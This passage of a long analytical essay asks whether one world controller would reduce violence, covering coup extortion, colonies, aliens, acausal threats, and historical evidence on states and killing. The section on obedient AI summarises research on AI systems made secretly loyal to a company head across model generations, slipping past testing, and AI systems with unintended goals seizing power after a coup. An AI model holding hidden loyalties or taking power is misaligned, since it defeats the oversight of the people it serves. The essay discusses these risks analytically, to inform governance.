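Guarding against coups uses resources even in years when nobody attempts one, and the guards can extort the government. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) models an army whose officers threaten to make a coup more likely unless the government raises military spending. The government may purge them, so they make the threat only if they expect to gain more than they risk.

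Suppose a government would concede up to 1 unit to avoid each percentage point of coup risk, and officers can raise the existing risk by half. Their threat is worth 1 unit if the existing risk is 2 percent and 10 units if it is 20 percent. Officers who expect to lose the equivalent of 3 units in a purge will threaten only a government whose existing risk is 20 percent.

Collier and Hoeffler tested a prediction that follows from this. Where coups are unlikely, a government that becomes more worried about them should cut its army, because fewer officers means fewer potential plotters. Where coups are likely, it should spend more on the army, because it is paying its own soldiers not to attack it. They found this pattern, and African governments were among those that spend more. Their African data for 1960 to 2001 include 145 plots that never became attempts, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful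 coups, so about 43 percent of attempts succeeded.

Unlike these governments, a world ruler would have no foreign enemy to deter, so it could make its army much smaller. But it would still need enough force to stop new rivals from arising, and whoever commanded that force could extort the ruler.

### Whether obedient AI would solve the problem

A ruler whose machines always obeyed would no longer depend on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and that can control robots in place of soldiers and workers. Dictators today need many people to fight, administer and produce for them, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one ruler could do all this work, so he could replace even the supporters who helped him take power.

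Succession might stop being a problem too, because coup leaders could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the history of palace coups is a poor guide to a single controller with such systems. But they are forecasting, and they stress that the risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote.

A single controller would still depend on AI systems, which could be secretly loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company, for example, could have his current systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until compromised systems were running the army. The army might then obey the company head instead of the ruler. Testing might not reveal the secret loyalty, especially if the builders understood the technology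 better than the inspectors did.

The systems might also have goals that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues think a coup that relied on such systems could succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the version of the report titled *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power this way makes an AI takeover much easier, because they have to trust the AI and can't easily also use humans to control it.

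Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. A ruler could protect himself the same way, by having each provider's systems watch the others' systems. But he would then depend on several providers, any of whom could conspire against him. To depend on no insiders at all, he would have to be sure that his machines were loyal without asking anyone else to check.

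### Colonies too far away to police

Even a ruler with no disloyal officials would have trouble governing other galaxies. If a colony in Andromeda renounced its allegiance, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way. A fleet traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light would need another 2.8 million years to get there. The colony would have at least 5.3 million years to prepare. If Millidge is right about defense, it would probably hold out.

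Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely, which could make concentrated power permanent. But strong defenses would also protect a colony that had broken away from a single controller.

The ruler's best chance of keeping distant settlements is to send settlers that will never want to leave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would make this feasible. Digital systems can preserve information by storing several copies and correcting any that disagree. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given position, and errors occur independently, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. More copies and frequent checks can reduce this almost without limit. An AI system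 could also work out what the stored values require in new circumstances, whereas a written constitution depends on people to interpret it, and they die and disagree.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it began with the support of most of the world's economic and military power and no outside force stopped it.

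Error correction can protect a stored list of values, but an AI system may not keep its values in a separate list, and what it learns could change what it wants. Error correction would not prevent such changes in a system that has spent a million years adapting to a new galaxy. The designers could keep unmodified copies of the original system to approve or reject later changes, but those copies would have to judge minds that knew far more than they did.

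The route settlers take also matters. Suppose that each time a colony founds another, there is a 1 percent chance that the new colony's values go wrong. After a chain of 100 colonies, the chance that values have gone wrong at least once is 63 percent. If probes fly directly from the Milky Way to each galaxy, as Sandberg proposes, the chance for each galaxy is 1 percent. On linear values, losing 1 percent of galaxies to a pointless use would be a small loss. The damage would be larger if the altered colonies made threats, and far larger if the original system had a hidden flaw, because every galaxy would then have it.

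Perfect copies of the ruler wouldn't guarantee peace either. If he wants to be in charge, a copy of him in Andromeda will want to be in charge too, and the two will be rivals. They have no reason to fight if he wants something that doesn't depend on who is in charge, such as a universe with as much art as possible.

### Other civilizations

A controller that united all of humanity's descendants could still meet aliens. Hanson, Martin and colleagues estimate when such a meeting might happen in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent other grabby civilizations from arising there, and last until another one displaces them.

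The model starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. Life may have had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet lasts. The chance of passing them all rises steeply with the time available. With six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce advanced life. Some stars will last more than a thousand times longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. They calculate that over 99 percent of it would appear after today, unless there were both fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planets that last 50 billion years.

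Grabby civilizations would explain the early date. If they fill the universe soon, nobody can arise later in the space they have taken, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before those civilizations arrived.

Three inputs determine the rest:

- Earth's history suggests the number of hard steps.
- The present date, which the researchers treat as a typical time for such a civilization to begin, sets how often they appear.
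- The empty sky suggests that they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because slow ones would be visible as large patches long before they arrived.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that such civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that ours could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only 0.15 percent of the 20 billion galaxies that Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could affect, so neighbors would take most of the galaxies that people with linear values count as reachable, no matter how humanity organized itself.

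These results depend on treating humanity's date as typical and on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the second assumption. Machines might spread without changing the look of the sky, so astronomers can rule out conspicuous civilizations but not quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues also allow for subtle changes. If expansion is slower too, they expect astronomers to find many long circular arcs in the sky, marking the edges of alien territory.

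The estimate bears on Carlsmith's worry that a civilization that limited competition might lose to aliens that hadn't. If humanity delayed its expansion by a million years to think, and would otherwise have met neighbors expanding at the same speed after 200 million years, it would lose less than 1 percent of its galaxies, because the border would end up slightly closer to home on every side. If the meeting would have come after 2 billion years, the loss would be ten times smaller. So a civilization would lose little territory to limits that slowed it down briefly, but it could lose most of its territory to limits that permanently lowered its speed.

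The model contains no war, because civilizations stop expanding where they meet. The earlier contest model gives a rough idea of how unity might matter if they kept competing. When two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 25, so a united humanity facing one alien civilization would be left with 25 on average. If humanity competes as ten separate groups, the 11 rivals together spend 91. The prize is then more likely to go to humans than if they were united, but the ten groups are left with only about 8 between them on average.

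Unity helps a lot in this example, though a single controller still loses 25 to the race. Ten groups could do as well by agreeing on one budget for the contest, even if they disagreed about everything else. A single controller also could not direct the response, because the frontier would lie hundreds of millions of light-years from any center, so the outcome would depend on the policy the settlers carried with them.

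Division has other effects that are hard to weigh. Aliens could set human groups against each other, and one reckless group could start a war that the rest had to fight. But one group might have values close enough to the aliens' to arrange a trade, while a single controller with a hostile temperament would be hostile to aliens along all of its borders.

### Threats from agents it could never meet

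Some writers worry about conflict between agents who can't affect each other at all. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma on planets too far apart to communicate. Because the copies run the same code on the same problem, they make the same choice. Each therefore does better if the program cooperates, although neither copy causes the other to do anything. Some decision theorists conclude that agents should consider such links when they choose. If the links also exist between agents who merely predict each other well, distant strangers could cooperate with or threaten each other without sending a message.

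An acausal threat would work like this:

1. Alice, in a region of the universe that Bob can never reach, works out that agents like Bob probably exist and care about suffering everywhere.
2. She commits to creating a great deal of suffering unless agents like Bob use some of their resources as she wishes, and she predicts whether they will.
3. Bob works out that agents like Alice probably exist and have made this commitment.
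4. Bob either complies, by building what Alice wants in his own region, or refuses.

Agents beyond a single controller's reach could still threaten it, because it couldn't disarm them. How vulnerable it was would depend more on its values than on its power. A controller that wanted to reduce suffering everywhere would be the natural target. One that cared only about its own territory could ignore suffering elsewhere, though a distant agent might instead threaten to create and torture copies of it.

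Such threats may not matter. Many philosophers hold that a choice should be judged only by what it causes, and Bob's choice causes nothing in Alice's region. An agent who reasons this way refuses to give in. If Alice can predict the refusal, she has no reason to make the threat. Some bargaining policies make ordinary threats unprofitable in the same way.

Bob also has to know whose threat to answer. For every imaginable Alice who wants him to build shrines, another may want him to demolish them, and he has no message, reputation or past behavior by which to judge which one is real. Alice can't see whether he complied, and he can't see whether she kept her word, so both must rely on predictions, which may be impossible to make about a mind as complex as one's own.

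Even an unlikely threat can then be worth giving in to. If Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a distant Alice exists and that her action depends on his, giving up $1,000 makes sense once the threatened loss exceeds $1 million. If his values are linear, some imaginable threat is always large enough to make him give in. An agent who reasoned this way would give in to whoever he could imagine making the biggest threat, which many people would take as proof that the reasoning is wrong. Bounded values avoid this if the bound limits how bad an outcome can be.

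Some danger could remain. A newly powerful AI system might commit itself to a way of making decisions before it understood these problems, and a universe much larger than the part we can see could contain very many possible extorters.

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one reader argued that the speed of light gives little protection, because civilizations moving apart faster than light could still end up in an acausal conflict that favors the attacker. Greenblatt replied that his 80 percent estimate for defense left out acausal interactions, and that he didn't think locust-like values were an especially serious problem there. The reader disagreed, arguing that agents who tried to maximize their acausal influence might be worse than ordinary locusts, because acausal interactions extend beyond our part of the universe and are more likely to involve many powers.

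Distance protects Bob's resources, since Alice can't seize or destroy anything he owns, but it doesn't protect distant things he cares about. It also prevents him from retaliating, which removes one of the main deterrents to extortion. But distance makes Alice's threat much harder to believe, and the claim that the attacker has the advantage assumes that she can overcome this. Nobody in the exchange explained how.

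### What a multipolar future would share

A multipolar future would meet the same aliens at about the same time. Acausal extorters could threaten it too, and having many independent agents makes it more likely that at least one would give in or start making such threats itself. A single controller has fewer chances to make either mistake, but if it made one, it could commit every galaxy it holds.

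Distance would make treaties harder to maintain, as well as a single ruler's control. A ban on extortion would last between galaxies only if the settlers' descendants kept to it, so it would have to be copied as reliably as a ruler's values. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that such copying is possible, it could preserve a treaty among many groups just as well as one person's wishes. If they are wrong, a single controller's domain would eventually split among several powers anyway, with no treaty to prevent conflict between them.

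Any dictatorship in a multipolar future would also face coups and succession struggles, and foreign rivals could make them worse. When King John of England died in 1216, leaving a nine-year-old heir, the French crown prince was already fighting to take the throne. A world ruler's heir would have no foreign rivals. But a coup against a single controller would decide who controls the whole world, rather than the tenth of it held by one state among ten. The other nine states might be democracies that have little trouble replacing their leaders.

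## What history shows about central authority and violence

A single controller would stop states from fighting each other, much as states once stopped clans, villages and feudal lords from doing so. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them live in a condition of war. If violence fell sharply as states formed, one authority over all states might reduce it further. Researchers have tested Hobbes's claim using skeletons, court records and descriptions of people who lived without governments, with mixed results.

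### Deaths in societies without states

The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley made the modern case for Hobbes in *War Before Civilization* (1996). Ferguson reports in *Pinker's List* (2013) that Keeley used nine archaeological cases to conclude that war probably caused 7 to 40 percent of prehistoric deaths. Turchin writes in *The War over War* that people in these societies were about ten times as likely to die in war as people in the twentieth century. Azar Gat's *War in Human Civilization* (2006) also describes war as common throughout prehistory.

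The psychologist Steven Pinker combined Keeley's cases with others in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He calculated that war caused an average of 15 percent of deaths across 21 prehistoric sites. He attributed about 3 percent of twentieth-century deaths to wars, genocides and famines for which governments were responsible.

Archaeologists get such percentages by counting skeletons with signs of violence, but they don't always agree on what counts as a sign. At Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Nubia more than 10,000 years old, the excavators found stone flakes in or near 24 of 59 skeletons, which gives a violent death rate of 41 percent. But many of the flakes were unworked chips that archaeologists would normally class as waste. A later specialist accepted only 4 violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, or about 10 percent. In a similar cemetery across the Nile, one person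 out of 39 had probably died violently.

Ferguson, an anthropologist, removes seven of Pinker's 21 cases. One had no violent deaths, three had only one each, and three duplicated other entries. This does little to lower the average, since some of the sites he removes had very low death rates. He mainly objects that the 14 remaining cases come from unusually violent times and places. Several are from the Pacific coast of North America, which was more violent than other regions of the continent with long archaeological records.

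A 2016 study of lethal violence in mammals, by José María Gómez and colleagues, supports Ferguson. In the Scientific American interview *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, he pointed out that the study found only about 2 percent of deaths to be violent in the earliest human populations it covered. If 15 percent of deaths among people without states were violent, people in the twentieth century were about a fifth as likely to die violently, but if the figure was 2 percent, they were more likely to.

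In *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), Pinker replies to critics that scattered remains from thinly spread bands could never provide overwhelming evidence that war is a recent invention. That is fair, but the same remains are also weak evidence for his own average.

The two figures may apply to different periods. Ferguson thinks war developed as societies became larger, more settled and more hierarchical. If so, people could have been fairly safe in small bands, less safe in settled societies without strong governments, and safer again under effective states.

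### What mobile foragers show

Anthropologists have also counted killings among recent foragers. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) took 21 societies of foragers who live in small, mobile bands from a standard sample of the world's cultures. They recorded every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each society, 148 in all.

Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of the killings in the 21 societies they studied were homicides and only a minority were war. In 55 percent of the cases with clear information, one person killed one other person. Many of these killings were over a woman, an insult or an earlier murder. Disputes between groups led to 34 percent of all the killings, but three-quarters of those took place among the Tiwi of Australia. In the other 20 societies, such disputes led to 15 percent of the killings.

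The economist Samuel Bowles, whose data Pinker had used, objects in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that the sample leaves out foragers who settled in rich fishing grounds, some of whom fought a great deal. In his own data, conflict between groups caused an average of 14 percent of deaths. He also points out that all 21 societies were, at least formally, under the authority of a state when anthropologists described them. Their low level of war might therefore be a result of states, which would support Hobbes.

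Fry and Söderberg's data also don't relate killings to population, so they can show that a killing was a homicide rather than an act of war, but not how likely anyone was to be killed. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings over about 50 years among roughly 1,500 !Kung people of the Kalahari, or about 29 per 100,000 people a year, although the !Kung are often described as peaceful. Lee himself rejects the Hobbesian reading of such evidence. In *Hunter-gatherers on the best-seller list* (2014), he finds serious flaws in how Pinker and like-minded writers use data on foragers.

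### When outside rule arrives

The most direct test of Hobbes would compare the same people before and after a state took control. Lee recorded no killings among the !Kung after 1955, a few years after a headman from the neighboring Tswana people began hearing their disputes. Bowles cites a history of the Inupiaq of Alaska that found very frequent violence between groups before the state established its authority.

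Australian patrols suppressed most clan fighting in the New Guinea highlands in the mid-twentieth century. Fighting returned to several districts in the 1970s, around the time Papua New Guinea became independent. This suggests that outside force had kept the peace without removing the reasons for fighting.

These comparisons usually begin after the state's arrival, so they can miss the violence of conquest. Fry and Söderberg object that some of the deaths Bowles counted as war were massacres of indigenous people by armed ranchers and settlers. Bowles answers that this affects only two of his 23 estimates, and that leaving them out lowers his average from 14 to 13 percent. But a comparison of violence with and without states should count those massacres as part of the violence of state expansion.

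### Skeletons from the ancient Middle East

The first states formed in the Middle East, where archaeologists can follow violence throughout the process. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak collected data on 3,539 skeletons from seven present-day countries for *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (2023). They counted weapon wounds and injuries to the upper part of the skull, which blows cause more often than accidents do. About 9 percent of the skeletons had such injuries.

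The table sets the Copper Age injury rate at 100. The figures are approximate conversions of the researchers' statistical results. The adjusted figures allow for differences between regions, towns and villages, and for battle sites and royal graves.

| Period (BCE) | Political setting | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic, to 4500 | Mostly small farming communities | 14 | 26 |
| Copper Age, 4500–3300 | First cities and early states | 100 | 100 |
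| Early Bronze Age, 3300–2000 | City-states, then the first empires | 25 | 45 |
| Middle Bronze Age, 2000–1550 | Courts, written laws and long-distance trade | 18 | 16 |
| Iron Age, 1200–400 | Large empires, after widespread collapse | 44 | 33 |

The Late Bronze Age is missing because it has only 65 skeletons. Baten and colleagues put the decline from the Copper Age to the Middle Bronze Age at about 6 percent, but this seems to be a slip, since their result implies a fall of more than 80 percent.

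Violence rose steeply while the first states were forming and fell once states had courts, laws and firm control of their territory. Baten and colleagues think these institutions may have caused this decline, although they don't claim to have proved it. They found that drought, population size and new weapons didn't explain the fall.

States compare less favorably with the Neolithic. In the unadjusted figures, Bronze Age states were somewhat more violent than the farming communities before them. After adjustment, the Middle Bronze Age looks safer than the Neolithic, but its figure of 16 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 66. So the best-run early states may only have reversed the rise in violence that came with cities and the first states.

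Some of the violence may also have moved elsewhere. Baten and colleagues suggest that Bronze Age states turned aggression outward, against other states, and relied more on professional soldiers. Soldiers who died on distant campaigns would often be missing from the cemeteries at home. A world authority could not turn its subjects' aggression outward, because it would have no foreign enemies.

### Homicide in Europe

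Records for Europe are much better. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) compiles about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics, taken from more than 90 publications. Eisner found that rates fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of their earlier level from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. In his estimates, as listed by HumanProgress, England had about 24 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century and the Netherlands had between 30 and 60, while fourteenth-century Florence had about 150. By the middle of the twentieth century, a typical rate in western Europe was about 1.

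The early figures are rough. London's royal judges recorded 145 homicides over the 25 years before 1278, or about six a year. The rate was about 15 per 100,000 people if the city had 40,000 residents, or about 7 if it had 80,000.

Medicine accounts for part of the decline, because people now survive injuries that would once have killed them (Marginal Revolution, *Long Term Trends in Homicide Rates*, 2011). But for medicine alone to explain a fall in the homicide rate from 24 to 1, doctors would have to save 23 of every 24 people who would have died of their injuries in the fifteenth century.

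The sociologist Norbert Elias had a theory that fits this decline. He argued that as rulers gained a monopoly on force and people came to depend on trade with strangers, everyday life became more predictable and people learned to control themselves. Eisner cautions that scholars devised most explanations of the decline, including those that credit stronger states, after they knew the trend. Violence among the elite fell especially steeply, which is consistent both with kings disarming their nobles and with a change in nobles' ideas of honor.

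State power can't fully explain long-term changes in homicide rates. Rates rose across the Western world between about 1960 and 1990, although governments were no weaker than before. Eisner suggests in *Modernity Strikes Back?* that both this increase and the long decline before it came from changes in shared ideals about how to live.

The decline also didn't require one ruler. It began earliest in northwestern Europe, which was divided among many states. Amsterdam's homicide rate fell from about 50 per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth. For much of that time the city belonged to the Dutch Republic, a loose federation whose provinces kept most of their powers. This is better evidence for the shared institutions discussed earlier than for a single controller.

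However, homicide figures leave out war. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps 5 million of the roughly 20 million people in the German lands, or 25,000 per 100,000, mostly through hunger and disease. An immediate fall in homicide from 50 to 1 per 100,000 a year would have taken about 500 years to save as many lives. Pacifying each state did little to protect Europeans from wars between states, which are the wars a world authority is supposed to end.

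### Killing by governments

States also kill people deliberately, including their own citizens. The political scientist R. J. Rummel called this "democide", which covers genocide, political murder, and deaths that governments knowingly cause through forced labor or starvation, but not deaths in combat. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments killed about 169 million people in this way between 1900 and 1987, compared with about 38 million killed in combat.

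Rummel collected high and low published estimates for each government and worked out a probable figure from them. Critics object that many of the sources were unreliable and that combining poor estimates doesn't produce a good one. His figure for the Soviet Union under Stalin was about 43 million. The historian Timothy Snyder, who could use archives that opened after the Soviet collapse, put the number of civilians Stalin's government deliberately killed at about 6 million, or 9 million with other foreseeable deaths. Tomislav Dulić, who studies mass violence in the Balkans, also found Rummel's figure for Yugoslavia under Tito far too high.

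The total also depends on what counts as deliberate. Rummel at first left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, but in 2005 he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and added 38 million deaths. He later added 50 million for colonial rule. Together these changes raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million.

Even with combat deaths added, the highest total is 300 million, or about 5 percent of the roughly 6 billion people who died in the twentieth century. That doesn't refute Pinker by itself, because it is only a third of his 15 percent for societies without states. But it is more than twice the 2 percent that Gómez and colleagues found for early populations.

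Rummel's more important finding is that the least restrained governments killed by far the most people, while democracies rarely killed their own citizens. This pattern holds even with lower figures for Stalin. It counts heavily against a single controller, whose power would be less restrained than any past dictator's, but it counts much less against a singleton with elections and courts.

Nazi Germany carried out most of its killing during a war of conquest, and the Khmer Rouge came to power in Cambodia through a civil war, so a ruler with no enemies left might have less reason to kill. But outside enemies also stopped both governments, and a world state would have none. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, until Vietnam invaded and drove them from power in 1979.

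### One empire or many states

The contrast between China and Europe is the nearest thing to a historical experiment with unity and division. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) compare the two regions, which are similar in size, in *Unified China and Divided Europe*. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years of the common era, while no state after Rome ruled a large part of Europe for more than a few decades.

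| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Wars before 1750 with more than 5 million deaths | 5 | 2 |
| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 (average) |
| Tax as a share of the cost of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |

Wars between settled states were more common in Europe, but China's worst wars killed more people because whole empires collapsed. One was the frontier general An Lushan's rebellion against the Tang dynasty, which began in 755. During the Mongol conquest in the thirteenth century, China's population fell by about 30 million, or nearly a third. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable drop in population, during the Black Death.

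The death tolls are speculative. Chinese officials stopped counting many people when the state broke down, so census figures can make a collapse look far worse than it was. In official records, the population drops from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty fell, but a modern estimate for the late third century is 23 million.

Low taxes in a united empire fit the contest model, because such an empire doesn't have to outspend neighbors of its own size. European governments, by contrast, spent much of their revenue on war. Ko and colleagues find that China grew faster in peacetime but lost more in crises.

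Suppose an empire of 100 million people has a 1-in-300 chance each year of a collapse that kills a third of them. Ten separate states of 10 million, each with the same risk, would lose the same number of people on average, about 110,000 a year. The empire would lose about 33 million people in a single collapse, while the ten states would lose about 3.3 million roughly every 30 years. On linear values the two are equally bad, as long as survivors can rebuild. Bounded values favor the ten states, because they would almost never all collapse together unless their collapses are connected.

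China rebuilt after its collapses, and by 1800 it had about 300 million people, more than ever before. None of the collapses permanently reduced what its people could achieve, so they provide little evidence about losses on the scale of the long-term future. A collapse with modern weapons might do permanent damage.

The count of great wars also stops too early to show whether unity or division is safer. Extending it to 1945 would add the Taiping civil war to China's side. That war, a religious leader's revolt against the Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. The longer count would also add the two world wars to Europe's side. Better weapons had made division more dangerous, and those wars killed more Europeans than the Taiping war killed Chinese.

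Nomads on the northern steppe may also have been a cause of both China's unity and its collapses. Ko and colleagues argue that the nomadic threat pushed China to unite, and estimate that each additional attack per decade made unification 6 to 8 percentage points more likely in the long run. They also note that nomads or people of nomadic origin played a part in the worst collapses before 1750. A world state with no frontier would face no such invasions and would not need to give a general like An Lushan a large frontier army. But an enormous war can also start inside an empire's borders, as the Taiping war did, although defeat by Britain in the Opium War had already weakened the Qing.

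Political division may also have encouraged economic growth. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe developed modern economic growth partly because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Rulers had to compete, and people with unwelcome ideas could move to another state. Columbus, for example, found support in Spain after Portugal had turned him down. Scheidel acknowledges that this competition also brought constant war in Europe and brutal conquest abroad. Other historians give more weight to coal, colonies or science, and it is hard to rule out any of these explanations because the breakthrough to modern growth happened only once.

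The benefit Scheidel describes is faster discovery, which is a strong reason not to unite the world while there is still much to discover. It would matter less to a civilization that had reached the limits of technology, though moral discoveries, if people can make them, might need competition for much longer.

### What carries over to a world without rivals

Strong states with working courts have often coincided with low rates of private killing, even in otherwise very different societies. A world authority could therefore plausibly prevent a great deal of fighting. In the Middle East, however, the most violent period was when states were forming, and several of China's worst wars accompanied a change of dynasty. This suggests that the struggle to create a single authority could be one of its greatest harms.

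The effect of states on violence is hard to separate from the effect of wealth. By the nineteenth century, homicide was lowest in the richest and most urban parts of Europe. States had grown stronger there, but people had also become better educated and had more to lose. So a poor world state might not reduce violence as much, and a rich world with many states might be peaceful anyway.

The cases available for study may also be unrepresentative. Anthropologists mostly described stateless peoples after states had already disturbed them, and archaeologists can study only communities that buried their dead where the bones survived. Records of violence are good for orderly states but may not exist for failed ones.

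No authority has ever ruled everyone within its reach with no possible rival. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) came closer than most. After more than a century of civil war, the shoguns kept the country at peace for over 200 years and severely limited contact with foreigners. Some 260 lords still ran their own lands and kept their own soldiers, so the shoguns guarded against revolt by requiring the lords' wives and heirs to live in the capital, in effect as hostages. They also banned Christianity and killed tens of thousands of people while suppressing a largely Christian uprising in 1637 and 1638. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports, which helped the shogun's domestic opponents overthrow him 15 years later.

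## Peace as a justification for seeking dominance

The Tokugawa shoguns gave Japan two centuries of peace, but they first had to win a civil war. People who want one power to rule have long argued that peace is worth such a struggle. Their practical argument for a single controller includes a step that the abstract argument leaves out, in which somebody has to try to take control while rivals can still resist.

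### From Rome to Kant

In Virgil's *Aeneid*, from the 20s BCE, the hero's dead father says that Rome's task is to impose peace, "to spare the conquered and war down the proud". In the record of his own achievements, the emperor Augustus, who ended a long series of civil wars, boasted of "peace won by victories" throughout the empire.

The historian Tacitus wrote the best-known reply. In his *Agricola*, from about 98 CE, a leader of tribes in what is now Scotland says of the Romans that "they make a desert and call it peace". Tacitus probably invented the speech, and he wrote an equally good one for the other side. In his *Histories*, a Roman general tells rebels in Gaul that there is no peace without armies, no army without pay and no pay without taxes. He adds that if they drove the Romans out, all the peoples would go to war with each other.

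The general was partly right. Provinces far from the frontiers saw little war for about two centuries, although Rome killed enormous numbers of people suppressing revolts in Judaea. But whoever commanded the army could take the throne. Between 235 and 284 more than 20 emperors held power, and most of them died violently.

The Italian poet Dante turned Rome's example into a general argument in *Monarchia*, written in the early fourteenth century. He argued that two rulers who disagree need a judge above them. If that judge has an equal, those two need a judge as well, so the chain can end only with one ruler of the world. Dante also expected this ruler to be fair, because his realm would stop only at the ocean, and "where nothing is left to desire, there can be no greed". This second claim is weak, because a ruler with no more land to gain may still want to decide what his subjects believe,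 or to use their resources for purposes they reject. Dante put his hopes in the emperor Henry VII, who marched into Italy in 1310 to restore imperial authority. Several cities resisted, and Henry died in 1313 without pacifying the country.

Hobbes also thought that peace requires a common judge, but he applied this to people within a state and did not call for a world ruler. In *Leviathan* he describes kings as living in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He thought this did much less harm than life without government, because a state that threatens its neighbors still protects its subjects' work. After he wrote, European states became stronger and private killing became rarer, but the states kept fighting each other with larger armies.

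In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant accepted that separate states live in a condition of war, but he preferred this to one power absorbing the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become "a soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He recommended a federation of free states that would renounce war among themselves. Neither dominance nor federation did well afterward. Napoleon dominated most of Europe by 1810 and lost his empire four years later to a coalition of rivals. The League of Nations, which resembled Kant's federation, failed to prevent the Second World War.

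### Russell and the American nuclear monopoly

In *The Bomb and Civilization*, written days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) called for an international authority with the only atomic bombs in the world. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse, so he described a second possibility, "less Utopian and less desirable", in which the United States would use its temporary superiority to make every other country disarm or join a close alliance with it. He thought this might take one or two short wars. Since he doubted that the United States would do this either, he hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough "to establish a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe".

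Scholars still disagree about how far Russell supported preventive war against the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that from 1945 to 1947 he publicly favored threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and said it would probably give in. By 1948 the Soviet Union had rejected an American plan for such control, and Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia. In May of that year Russell still endorsed the policy in a private letter, but he no longer thought the Russians would yield without war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* defends him as a pacifist who allowed rare exceptions and made the threat to prevent a war.

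Russell's position depends on comparing risks, though he didn't put numbers on them. Suppose a war with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb would kill 10 million people, and a war afterward would kill 100 million. Starting the early war would save lives on average only if the later war was otherwise more than 10 percent likely. If a threat of war had a 60 percent chance of working, making it would lead to 4 million deaths on average, so it would save lives on average if the later war was otherwise more than 4 percent likely. Russell thought a later war was close to certain without a world government.

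The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war followed. That doesn't prove the risk was below 4 percent, because the two sides may have been lucky. But Perkins points out that Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence. He may also have been wrong to expect a short early war, since the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. The calculation also assumes that the winner would keep control and use it well.

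Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join, starting without it if it refused, and letting it join later. He argued in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) that American policy during the country's nuclear monopoly had made an agreement on international control less likely. He warned that once another country could make atomic bombs in quantity, the United States would suffer greatly without such an agreement.

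### The 1992 plan to prevent a rival

The United States became the only superpower when the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Two months later, Pentagon officials completed a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a secret document for planning military forces and budgets. According to the excerpts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), its first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as dangerous as the Soviet Union had been. The United States would use its military strength to deter competitors from even aspiring to a larger global role, and would look after the interests of other industrial countries well enough that they had no reason to challenge it.

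The officials presented this as a plan for peace as well as for American advantage. *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a history of the draft, reports that they wanted to limit international violence, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and extend a "zone of peace" among democracies. They had some reason to think other countries would welcome this. In the war to free Kuwait in 1991, 27 countries sent forces to the American-led coalition, and its partners contributed $53.8 billion in money and supplies toward the American bill of $61.1 billion.

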